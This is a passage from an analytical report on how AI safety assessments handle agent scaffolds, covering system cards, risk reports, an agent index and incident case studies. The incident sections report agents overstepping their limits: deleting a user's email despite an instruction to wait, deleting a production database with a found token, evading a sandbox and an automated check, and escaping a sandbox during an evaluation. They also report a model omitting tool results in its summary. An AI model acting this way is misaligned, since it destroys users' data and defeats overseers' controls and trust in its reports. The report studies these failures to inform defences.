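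The measure also suits a risk that arises inside the company. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. A model can speed up its developer's research without ever reaching a customer, so an assessment at release would come too late.

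*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, says that Anthropic raised its rating for automated research from "very low" in February to "low", and held the new rating with less confidence because the best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It repeated that change in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and attributed it to recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests, so the change concerned behavior more than capability.

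In August Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. It gave METR a private version of the report with less confident wording. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

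The difference of three hundredths matters because readers of the public report would have concluded that the company was below its threshold, when the evidence did not establish which side it was on. Brinsa writes that METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning.

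METR published this review on 5 November along with a broader study of the pace of research at the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. That range includes the threshold of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

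Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The concern is understandable, since any competitor could use a description of a scaffold that accelerates AI research. But as safety judgements depend more on private scaffolds, developers will want to publish less of the evidence for those judgements.

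Anthropic was more tentative. Cotra reports that in early November the company wrote, in the S-1 filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In nine months it had gone from asking employees about three months of modest improvements to forecasting its own pace of progress. No test of a current model in any scaffold could confirm or refute such a forecast.

### Astra and the easier direction of proof

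OpenAI faced a different task with Astra because it concluded that the model did have the dangerous capability. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. By OpenAI's account, Astra can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step direction, provided it has "the right tools and access". Kovacs (2026) explains the designation in similar terms in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (zero-days are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about).

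OpenAI did not tie this conclusion to one named scaffold, and it had less need to. A developer can show that a model is able to do something by finding a single scaffold in which it does, but ruling out an ability requires considering every scaffold that users might build while the model is available. A better scaffold could only strengthen the finding about Astra, so the finding needs no allowance for later improvements. The finding also does not attribute the ability to the model alone, since someone without the right tools and access might get much less out of the model.

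OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might reach the Critical level, and changed its assessment after gathering more evidence and running further tests. Anthropic had no equivalent decision to make about Opus 4.6, because its policy set no formal threshold for cybersecurity. With a code editor, several terminal sessions and standard security tools, Opus 4.6 solved nearly every problem on one public benchmark within 30 attempts. Anthropic concluded that its existing cybersecurity tests could no longer track progress.

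After a finding like OpenAI's, the safety case has to become a control argument. OpenAI wrote that the Critical designation required stronger safeguards. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company planned to release the model broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full cyber capabilities.

How well such a limit works with a different scaffold depends on where OpenAI enforces it. If OpenAI withholds a tool from most customers, a capable attacker may be able to write a replacement. If OpenAI's servers block dangerous requests, the limit applies whatever scaffold the customer uses, but an attacker can still try to split the work into requests that each look harmless. Tests of Astra's safeguards would therefore need to include scaffolds that split up a task, even though the finding about its capability already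 holds.

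## Safety documents for agent products

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and launched Dots on 29 September. Dots run on Astra, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Their scaffold gives the model a cloud computer, lasting memory and connections to a customer's apps. Some of the card's results may not hold in that scaffold. Developers have no settled rule for what to publish when they build a new kind of product on an existing model.

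OpenAI has documented the safety of its agent products in three main ways: a new system card for the product, an addendum to an existing card, or a reference to the underlying model's card.

| Release | Date | Model trained for it? | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | Yes | Own card, same day |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | Yes | Own card, 25 February |
| Operator on o3 | 23 May 2025 | Yes | Addendum, same day |
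| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | No | Reference to the o3 card |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Yes | Own card, same day |
| GPT-5 pro mode | 7 August 2025 | No | Covered in the GPT-5 card, with separate biology tests |
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | Yes | Addendum, same day |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Probably not | None of its own |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Probably not | None of its own |
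| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | No | Covered in the GPT-5.5 card, with some separate tests |
| Dots | 29 September 2026 | Runs on Astra | Safety post, same day |

### Cards written for a product

OpenAI's Operator clicks and types on websites for its user. OpenAI started from its safety work on GPT-4o, the underlying model, and added tests and safeguards for what the model could do with a browser. The *Operator System Card* (2025) lists three risks: harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and prompt injections on websites, which are instructions that attackers hide in material the model reads. OpenAI's safeguards included refusing high-risk tasks, asking the user before critical actions, and monitoring what the agent did.

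OpenAI still gave Operator the same risk ratings as GPT-4o: medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. These categories concern severe harms, so an agent that pays the wrong person would not affect the ratings. A product can therefore become more hazardous to its users while its ratings stay the same.

OpenAI's deep research reads many web pages and writes a report. Before launching it to Pro subscribers, OpenAI ran its usual tests and some extra ones on browsing, strengthened the protection of personal information published online, and trained the model to resist malicious instructions on web pages. It did more testing before widening access. But OpenAI published the system card about three weeks after the launch, so the first customers had to rely on the earlier tests without seeing the results.

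OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* covers a product that combines deep research with Operator's browser. The product also has a command line with limited network access and can connect to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI added safeguards because the command line was new and the product would reach more people. It also decided to treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, which activated further safeguards. In April it had judged that o3 did not reach High in any category.

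The tools may not have caused that change, because ChatGPT agent used a new model from the o3 family as well as a new scaffold. Either way, a customer who had only o3's system card would have seen a classification that no longer applied.

### Addenda

In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator from GPT-4o to o3. It trained the new model against prompt injection and other product risks with the same datasets and techniques as before, then repeated the product tests. OpenAI reported that the results matched or exceeded those of the GPT-4o version.

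OpenAI could not compare versions on its test for restricted personal data, because it wrote the test after the first version launched and its newer test software no longer supported that version. A developer who wants to know whether an update has made a product less safe has to keep the old configuration working.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* covers GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further on real coding tasks. Customers could run it through Codex on their own computers or in the cloud, so the addendum had to address at least two configurations. The same mistake can have different consequences in each, for example because an agent on a laptop may be able to reach its owner's other files.

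Some addenda are nearly as broad as a full system card, so the label "addendum" doesn't show how much OpenAI retested. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), written for the model GPT-6.1 Terra, covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations, deception and whether the model respects an automatic reviewer of its actions. It also includes a honeypot test, which gives the model a tempting chance to cheat on a difficult hacking problem.

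### Pro modes and the model's own card

OpenAI's pro modes use more computing power for each answer. In recent ones, software appears to run several attempts in parallel and select the best, which would make each mode a small scaffold around a model that customers can also use directly.

When OpenAI released o3-pro, it referred customers to the o3 system card because both used the same underlying model. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the point of a *system* card is that "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He did not demand a full assessment every time, but if OpenAI had skipped one because it expected similar results, he wanted the company to say so.

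The GPT-5 system card describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking in a parallel setting, and treats the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for the pro mode's. OpenAI also tested the pro mode itself on biology, because the ordinary model was near the High threshold there and parallel attempts could raise its scores.

Later pro modes got less attention. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) noticed this by accident, as they describe in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. They had spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking model. On questions about scientific figures, the pro version scored 78.3 per cent without tools, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. When they looked for official safety results to compare with this, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card. Neither did GPT-5.4 Pro, which they considered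 probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk.

They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests would cover it too. After readers replied, they added that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that pro "models" were probably scaffolding. Their title is therefore too strong. OpenAI had tested and reported on the ordinary model but published no safety results for the more capable system that customers could buy.

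OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) returns to the approach taken with GPT-5. It generally uses the results for ordinary GPT-5.5 as a proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro, but OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the Pro setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

Google went further in August 2025, when it published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a mode that also explores several lines of thought in parallel. This shows that developers can produce a card for such a mode.

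### What carries over from the model's card

A reader who replied to Mahajan's post suggested why OpenAI might think a pro mode needs no card. Written out, the argument is:

1. A pro mode uses a model that OpenAI has already tested.
2. Customers can build something similar by calling the ordinary model many times and having a model choose the best answer.
3. OpenAI's tests of the ordinary model show that it is safe even in a scaffold that someone has built for misuse.
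4. Therefore the pro mode adds no risk that the tests did not cover.

Line 3 is the scaffold premise. If the tests established it, a second card would be unnecessary. OpenAI tested GPT-5's pro mode on biology, which suggests that the company does not rely on the premise close to a threshold.

For parallel attempts, a reader can partly check line 3 against the model's card. A model that completes a task 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of completing it at least once in 16 independent attempts. A mode that only selects among those attempts can succeed at most 56 per cent of the time, and will succeed less often if it doesn't always select a successful attempt. So a card covers a 16-attempt mode fairly well if it reports the best of 16 or more attempts, as Anthropic did for most of its AI research tests of Opus 4.6, but not if it reports an average score. Even the best single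 attempt would not cover a mode that combines parts of several attempts into a better answer.

Refusals are harder to predict. If a model complies with a certain harmful request 1 per cent of the time, there is a 15 per cent chance that it complies at least once in 16 attempts. Tests of single answers cannot show whether the customer would receive the harmful answer, because that depends on the selection step, which might favour refusals or the most complete response.

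Adding a browser to a model does not change its weights, so the model keeps what it knows. But it may now be able to look up a laboratory procedure that it could not explain before. A test of the model's recall therefore sets only a lower limit on what the agent can find out.

Resistance to prompt injection carries over much less reliably. A model without tools never receives hostile text in a tool result, and Bai and colleagues' experiments showed how much the success of attacks can depend on the scaffold. An agent also encounters more attacks, which raises the risk even if each attack is no more likely to succeed. In an invented example, a model follows one hostile instruction in 1,000. Someone who uses it for occasional questions may never paste one in, but an always-on agent that reads the same person's email and encounters three a day has about a two-in-three chance of following at least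 one within a year.

System cards for models have begun to include tests of this kind. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known attacks that arrive through connectors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers unintended communication between agents, including how the model reacts to messages from outside agents. An agent product's safety document has better support if it cites such a card than if it cites tests in chat, though the product's memory and permissions may still differ from those tested.

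OpenAI is cautious about applying results from one setting to another. It tested GPT-5.5 by having the model continue, from the middle, recent sessions in which OpenAI staff had used coding agents. It simulated the tool responses so that the model could not affect real systems. The simulation was convincing, since a model asked to pick out the original session was right only 52.5 per cent of the time. The monitor rated 0.01 per cent of cases as misalignment at its second-highest severity level, and none at the highest. Even so, OpenAI did not regard these results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, because external use differs from internal use. The difference between a chat test and a personal assistant that runs for months is presumably larger.

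The argument also assumes that the card describes the version on sale. In December 2024, Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI appeared to have tested a different version of o1 from the one it released. He asked the company which results applied to the full model and got no substantive reply. Even the findings about knowledge are uncertain when a card may describe a different version.

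### Protection that belongs to one product

A product's scaffold can also make the model behave better than tests of the model alone suggest. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on the claude.ai chat service, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, and through the API with no system prompt. The model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

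The two set-ups used the same model, so the extra protection comes from the claude.ai configuration. A company that builds its own product through the API cannot cite the claude.ai result in its safety case unless it tests its own instructions, even if they are similar to claude.ai's.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use separately, against attackers who adapted their methods. Opus 5 was more resistant than Opus 4.8 in all three. Separate results are more useful to customers than a combined figure, because a company that sells a browser agent can check the browser result.

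For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported tests of the base model without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour was good enough. This is a cautious choice for customers who write their own scaffolds, since they may not have those safeguards. The tests do not cover hazards that a scaffold adds, such as a saved note that contains an attacker's instruction.

Some protections depend on both the model and the scaffold. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to follow a policy on when to ask the user before a risky action, but the policy is text in the system message, which API developers can change. A good test result under OpenAI's policy is some evidence that the model will follow a different policy, but a developer who writes a lax one will get an agent that rarely asks before risky actions.

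The main public safety document for Dots appears to be OpenAI's launch-day post, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). It describes a protected workspace for each Dot, secure sign-ins, rules that users can set and a separate check before a Dot acts. A control argument based on these safeguards would need to establish, for example, how often the separate check lets a harmful action through and whether a user's rules can weaken that check. Tests of Astra in another scaffold could not establish either point.

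OpenAI published separate system cards for Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent, which all had newly trained models as well as new scaffolds. The pro modes, which reused a model, got at most partial retests, and Dots got a post. This evidence covers only one company and a few releases, but it suggests that a new model leads to a formal assessment more reliably than a new scaffold does. That practice is poorly suited to products whose main novelty is their scaffold.

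### Thirty agents compared

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* allows a comparison with the wider industry. Its researchers found 95 candidates with the help of language models and kept 30. Each agent had to:

- work with limited supervision towards complex goals, and be able to change things outside the conversation;
- be publicly available, suitable for general tasks and usable without programming skills;
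- be prominent in at least one way, such as attracting 10,000 searches or coming from a company worth at least $1 billion.

The survey covers 12 chat agents, 5 browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows. These are prominent products, and the survey's percentages may not apply to smaller ones. The cut-off date of 31 December 2025 also excludes Dots and Muse. Meta released Muse about three weeks before Dots, according to *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI* (Wright, 2026).

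The paper identifies only four system cards specific to an agent, for ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code. The paper does not explain the difference, but the lower count may exclude addenda and sections within a model's card. The paper's website, *The AI Agent Index*, covers only the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy and reports that four of them disclose any safety evaluations of the agent.

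The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, from sandboxing to known incidents, and found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases. Information was missing in 66 per cent of cases for business agents, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat agents.

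These gaps do not show that a company did no testing. The researchers used only public information, and wrote "None found" when they found nothing and "None" only when they had confirmed that nothing existed. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23 per cent replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on four agents. A company might also have shown its results privately to large customers. The researchers recorded information about the agent and not the underlying model, so a product that relies on a good model card could still have an almost empty entry.

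For many business products, a model card would not make up for missing agent safety documents. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among models from several providers, so no single card applies. The scaffold's seller may not know which model a customer will use, and the model's developer may never see the scaffold. Either could test some common combinations, but there is little sign in the index that they publish the results.

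The lack of public results limits what outsiders can conclude. A customer who wants to write a safety case for one of these agents would have to test it or persuade the developer to share evidence. For example, Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, had one of the highest levels of autonomy in the index, but the researchers found no safety evaluation or outside testing specific to it. Security researchers had found several ways to attack it with prompt injections.

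Extensive disclosure doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, but it was also one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Some agents with less disclosure may have had just as many problems that nobody had looked for.

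## Incidents with deployed agents

System cards mostly describe how a model or agent behaved before customers used it, while incident reports come from actual use. The best-documented reports identify which layer of the scaffold was involved and which assumption about it was wrong.

### An inbox and a missing instruction

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox before she let it work on her real one in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began moving old mail to the trash in bulk. Yue sent it four messages from her phone in about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director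 handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

Yue blamed compaction. She said that the real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to summarise the working history, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, written by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, accepts this explanation and adds that the instruction existed only in the chat, not in a file that OpenClaw reloads.

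The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that no session logs or developer post-mortem are public. Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. OpenClaw's developers also fixed several compaction bugs that month, so a software fault may have contributed.

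The agent may have ignored the four messages because OpenClaw did not recognise them as commands to stop. OpenClaw has code that checks incoming messages for certain phrases and stops the agent when it finds one. The next version added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue had typed both, and the older code probably recognised neither. Compaction is a less likely explanation, because OpenClaw normally keeps the most recent part of a conversation word for word.

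Two assumptions therefore seem to have failed: that an instruction in the chat would stay in the model's input for the whole job, and that a typed message would stop the agent. Weeks of success with the test inbox were little evidence for the first, because by Yue's account the size of the real inbox triggered compaction. Likewise, a developer whose safety tests all fit inside the context window has little evidence that instructions will stay in the model's input during longer jobs.

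Whether an instruction stays in the model's input depends on the scaffold's design and settings. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes an agent that keeps all the user's messages when it limits the number of messages in its history. OpenClaw now tries to keep the user's current request in the summary. But OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes a "deliberately lossy" fallback for when a summary fails its quality checks, and pending requests may then be lost.

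OpenClaw can also put sections of a rules file back into the model's input after compaction. A code change by efe-arv and jalehman lets whoever runs the agent choose the sections or turn the feature off. So, as with Codex, the version number alone does not identify the configuration.

After the deletion, Yue's agent apologised and saved a rule requiring explicit approval before it acts. That rule is more likely to survive compaction than a chat message, but it only works if the model follows it.

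### A database and a forgotten token

Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he describes using Cursor, a commercial coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 and safety rules in the project's settings. On 24 April 2026 the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing changes. It ran into a credential problem and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

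The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to make the request. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, apparently along with its backups. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

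Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that the company later recovered the data. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and says this one had the broadest access available. He concedes that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Crane also believed that Railway's only recent backups had been on the deleted volume, but Abdelwahab says the company keeps others off-site.

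They agree that the deletion was possible because the token gave the agent far more access than its task required and Railway's programming interface deleted volumes immediately. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. Futurism warns that his account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation from the text it has, and that explanation may not give the real cause. The confession is better evidence of what text the agent had than of why it acted. It quoted a rule against destructive git commands, so that rule was probably still in the text, unlike Yue's instruction, which had apparently gone missing. However, the agent had sent a request to a hosting company, and a written rule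 may not cover an action its author did not think of.

The assumption that an agent working in staging could not affect production was wrong. What the agent could affect depended on which credentials it could find, so this was mainly a failure of permissions. A safety test of Opus 4.6 in Cursor could have revealed the problem only if the test computer also had a powerful token in an unrelated file.

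Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that deletions through the programming interface would also be reversible for 48 hours, and named the incident as the reason. Its documentation now describes a file-deletion command that will not run when an AI agent calls it.

### Long runs inside OpenAI

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI reported problems with the internal model that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős two months earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use it under monitoring. The company then saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

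In one case the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox should have blocked this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it in record-setting entries.

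In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After an automated check blocked its first attempt, the model found a way round it and wrote openly that this was its purpose. OpenAI concluded that a sequence of actions that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

Both cases involve the layer that restricts actions. OpenAI had relied on blocking an action to end the attempt, and on checking actions one at a time to catch a harmful plan. Short tests were unlikely to reveal the weakness in the sandbox, because the model took more than half an hour to find it.

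OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, after finding that its models got worse at this over long runs.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at it.
- It made long runs easier for users to inspect and control.

OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

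The replay is useful evidence, but OpenAI published no counts. OpenAI also notes that a replayed model may not repeat its earlier behaviour, because its output is partly random and the original environment is hard to recreate exactly. A replay with no incident may therefore only mean that the model did not attempt the behaviour in that run. The replayed cases were failures OpenAI already knew about, so the results are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

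One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the mild outcome was partly luck. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often, so the current version may differ from the one used in the replay.

### A garbled tool result

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case from November 2025 that involved a faulty scaffold in a test, not a deployed agent. An automated auditor was testing an early version of the model and simulating both the user and the tools. The model was exploring the files on a simulated computer, including one meant to tempt it into bad behaviour.

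The auditor made a formatting mistake, and the model received two malformed versions of that file. One contained harmless advice about using the computer, and the other contained instructions for escaping containment and avoiding retraining. The model told the simulated user only about the harmless version.

In audits of the model, Anthropic found only two cases where it omitted tool results, and did not consider them particularly concerning in themselves. In one, the model ignored invented news reports of a scandal at Anthropic and gave the user a false summary of its search results. The audits involved no real users and caused no harm. Anthropic thinks the most likely cause of the omissions is training that taught the model to ignore malformed or suspicious tool results, which helps it resist prompt injection.

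Still, the assumption that failed is common. Users often rely on an agent's report because they do not see the raw tool results. If a fault in the scaffold makes a genuine warning look like an attack, a model trained to ignore attacks may leave the warning out of its report. A developer who wants people to see such warnings should have the scaffold record tool results separately and show them to a reviewer, instead of relying on the model to mention them.

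### Limits outside the model

After the two deletions, several engineers argued that code outside the model has to enforce limits on what an agent does. VelvetShark writes in a guide that "Prompts aren't enforcement", and Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes a working version in his own phone assistant. The scaffold treats every tool as able to change data unless it is labeled read-only. When the model calls such a tool, the scaffold holds the call and shows the user a confirmation box. The approval expires after ten minutes and covers only the exact operation shown.

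Lambert believes this kind of control would have stopped both deletions, and it probably would in an assistant with a fixed list of tools like his. But the agents in both cases could run general commands, and a label on the command line doesn't show whether a particular command reads or deletes data. If the scaffold held every command for approval, users would face constant requests and, like Claude Code's users, might approve nearly all of them. Lambert also accepts that his assistant and its subagents can't change anything in the background, a limit that would rule out much of what people buy an always-on agent to do.

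The incidents involved several kinds of limit, which depend on different things:

| Limit | What enforces it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the chat | The model | Compaction, or the model acting anyway |
| Rule in a file | The model | A setting that stops the scaffold reloading it, or the model acting anyway |
| Approval step | The scaffold | A new tool that bypasses the step, or a user who approves without reading |
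| Narrow access token | The outside service | A broader token within the agent's reach |
| Delayed deletion | The outside service | Another way to delete the data without the delay |

Moving a limit out of the model turns a trustworthiness argument into a control argument. For an email agent, it might run:

1. The agent can delete email only through the tools in its scaffold.
2. Each of those tools holds a deletion until the user approves it.
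3. Users reject deletions they do not want.
4. Therefore the agent will not delete email that its user wants to keep.

Engineers can check lines 1 and 2 by reading and testing the code, which gives stronger evidence than a long record of good behaviour. The argument also does not depend on the model remembering an instruction. But both lines describe only one version of the scaffold. If the developer adds a command line or connects another email service, the agent may have a way to delete mail without approval. The developer then has to renew the safety case, even though the model is the same and the old approval step still works.

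Limits in an outside service are less affected by changes to the scaffold. Railway's 48-hour delay applies whichever scaffold a customer uses, but it protects only data stored with Railway.

Enforcement code can also have faults. The OpenClaw release that added the stop phrases included more than a dozen security fixes, several of them to approvals and the sandbox. And a new model can expose an existing weakness, as OpenAI's did. Shaket, who wants permissions and sandboxing enforced as infrastructure, begins with a July incident in which a frontier lab's agents escaped their sandbox during an evaluation and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A control argument therefore also depends on the model, because a sandbox that contained one model may not contain a more persistent one.

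### What incident reports leave out

A single incident can refute a claim that something cannot happen, but it cannot show how often it happens. If ten similar deletions became public, the rate would be one in 1,000 if agents had done 10,000 comparable jobs, and one in 10 million if they had done 100 million. Nobody has published the number of comparable jobs for OpenClaw or Cursor. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use, so it could presumably calculate a rate for its own model, but it has not published one.

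Reporting is also very uneven. Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, and speakers discussed it on the main stage of a major technology conference (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Her job made the story newsworthy. On Railway's forum, the user johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. The post got no replies. Nobody has verified the report, but if it is accurate, the failure was much like Crane's.

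Public databases of incidents inherit this bias. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS draws on three reports, and the OECD's incident monitor describes Yue's case in an AI-generated summary. Both help people find cases, but their totals depend partly on which incidents journalists chose to cover.

Most serious incidents have several causes. The PocketOS loss required a model that requested a deletion, a token with too many permissions, and a service that carried out the request at once. Changing any one of these might have prevented it. Controlled tests such as Bai and colleagues' can keep the model fixed and change the scaffold, but a case report describes only one combination of model and scaffold.

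The people who know most about an incident may have reasons to emphasise some causes over others. Crane, who had already contacted lawyers, blamed Cursor and Railway and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. Abdelwahab admitted faults in Railway's design but also stressed that agents misinterpret tasks, and he recommended Railway's own agent tools as safer.

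## Which changes reopen a safety assessment

An incident can make a developer reassess a product, but only after something has gone wrong. Company frameworks and laws name other events that require reassessment. To see whether a new scaffold is one of them, suppose a developer fully assesses a model in June and releases it. In December, the developer gives the model persistent memory and lets it call subagents, without changing the weights.

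Feakins and colleagues write that a safety case covers deployment "in a given context". Memory and subagents change that context, so the June argument at least needs checking. The rules are less direct, because most of them depend on how much a change raises the risk, and the developer is the first to judge that.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a dangerous-capability threshold not covered by existing safeguards. The December change could fit two of OpenAI's examples: an agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, and a significant change in an existing model's deployment, such as "significant new features", that makes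 an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable".

OpenAI writes two such reports, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. The capabilities report might still be valid after the December change, because OpenAI's policy is to test with the "best presently-available scaffolds". The June results still apply if the testers' scaffold already had memory and subagents at least as good as the product's. Otherwise, the results may be out of date, because some thresholds refer to tools. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity mentions "a tool-augmented model", and one route to the Critical level in biology is a model connected to laboratory equipment. A new tool could take a model over either threshold without further training.

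The safeguards report is more vulnerable to such changes. OpenAI suggests that such a report could claim that a misaligned model can't cause harm because the system gives it no suitable output channels or "mechanisms to persist". A developer who relied on that claim would undermine it by later adding memory. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next, which saves work but makes it easy to carry over such a claim without checking it.

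Under this policy, OpenAI has to decide whether the June reports still apply before it knows how the new configuration behaves, and the best way to find out would be to run the tests it is deciding whether to run. An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, settles ambiguous cases. The policy sets no minimum evidence for that decision, such as a quick rerun of the old tests in the new scaffold.

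OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows quick reruns but does not require them. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, and wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Under the newer document, the company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed.

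OpenAI makes a firmer commitment for models subject to the EU AI Act. It will carry out a new risk assessment and update the model's report if the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". One example it gives is that the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". This example would cover the December change if OpenAI made the change and judged the extra risk material. If a customer built the same memory and subagents through the API, the general rule could still apply, but the example would not, because the customer's scaffold is not one of OpenAI's systems.

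OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, so the June model would be due for a check in December. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed" or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A model with the same weights might not meet the first condition if, as Gertler and colleagues argue, a test score belongs to the whole configuration.

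The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The newer one covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so a scaffold change might matter under it but not under the older policy. The deletions of Yue's emails and Crane's database would be far below either threshold.

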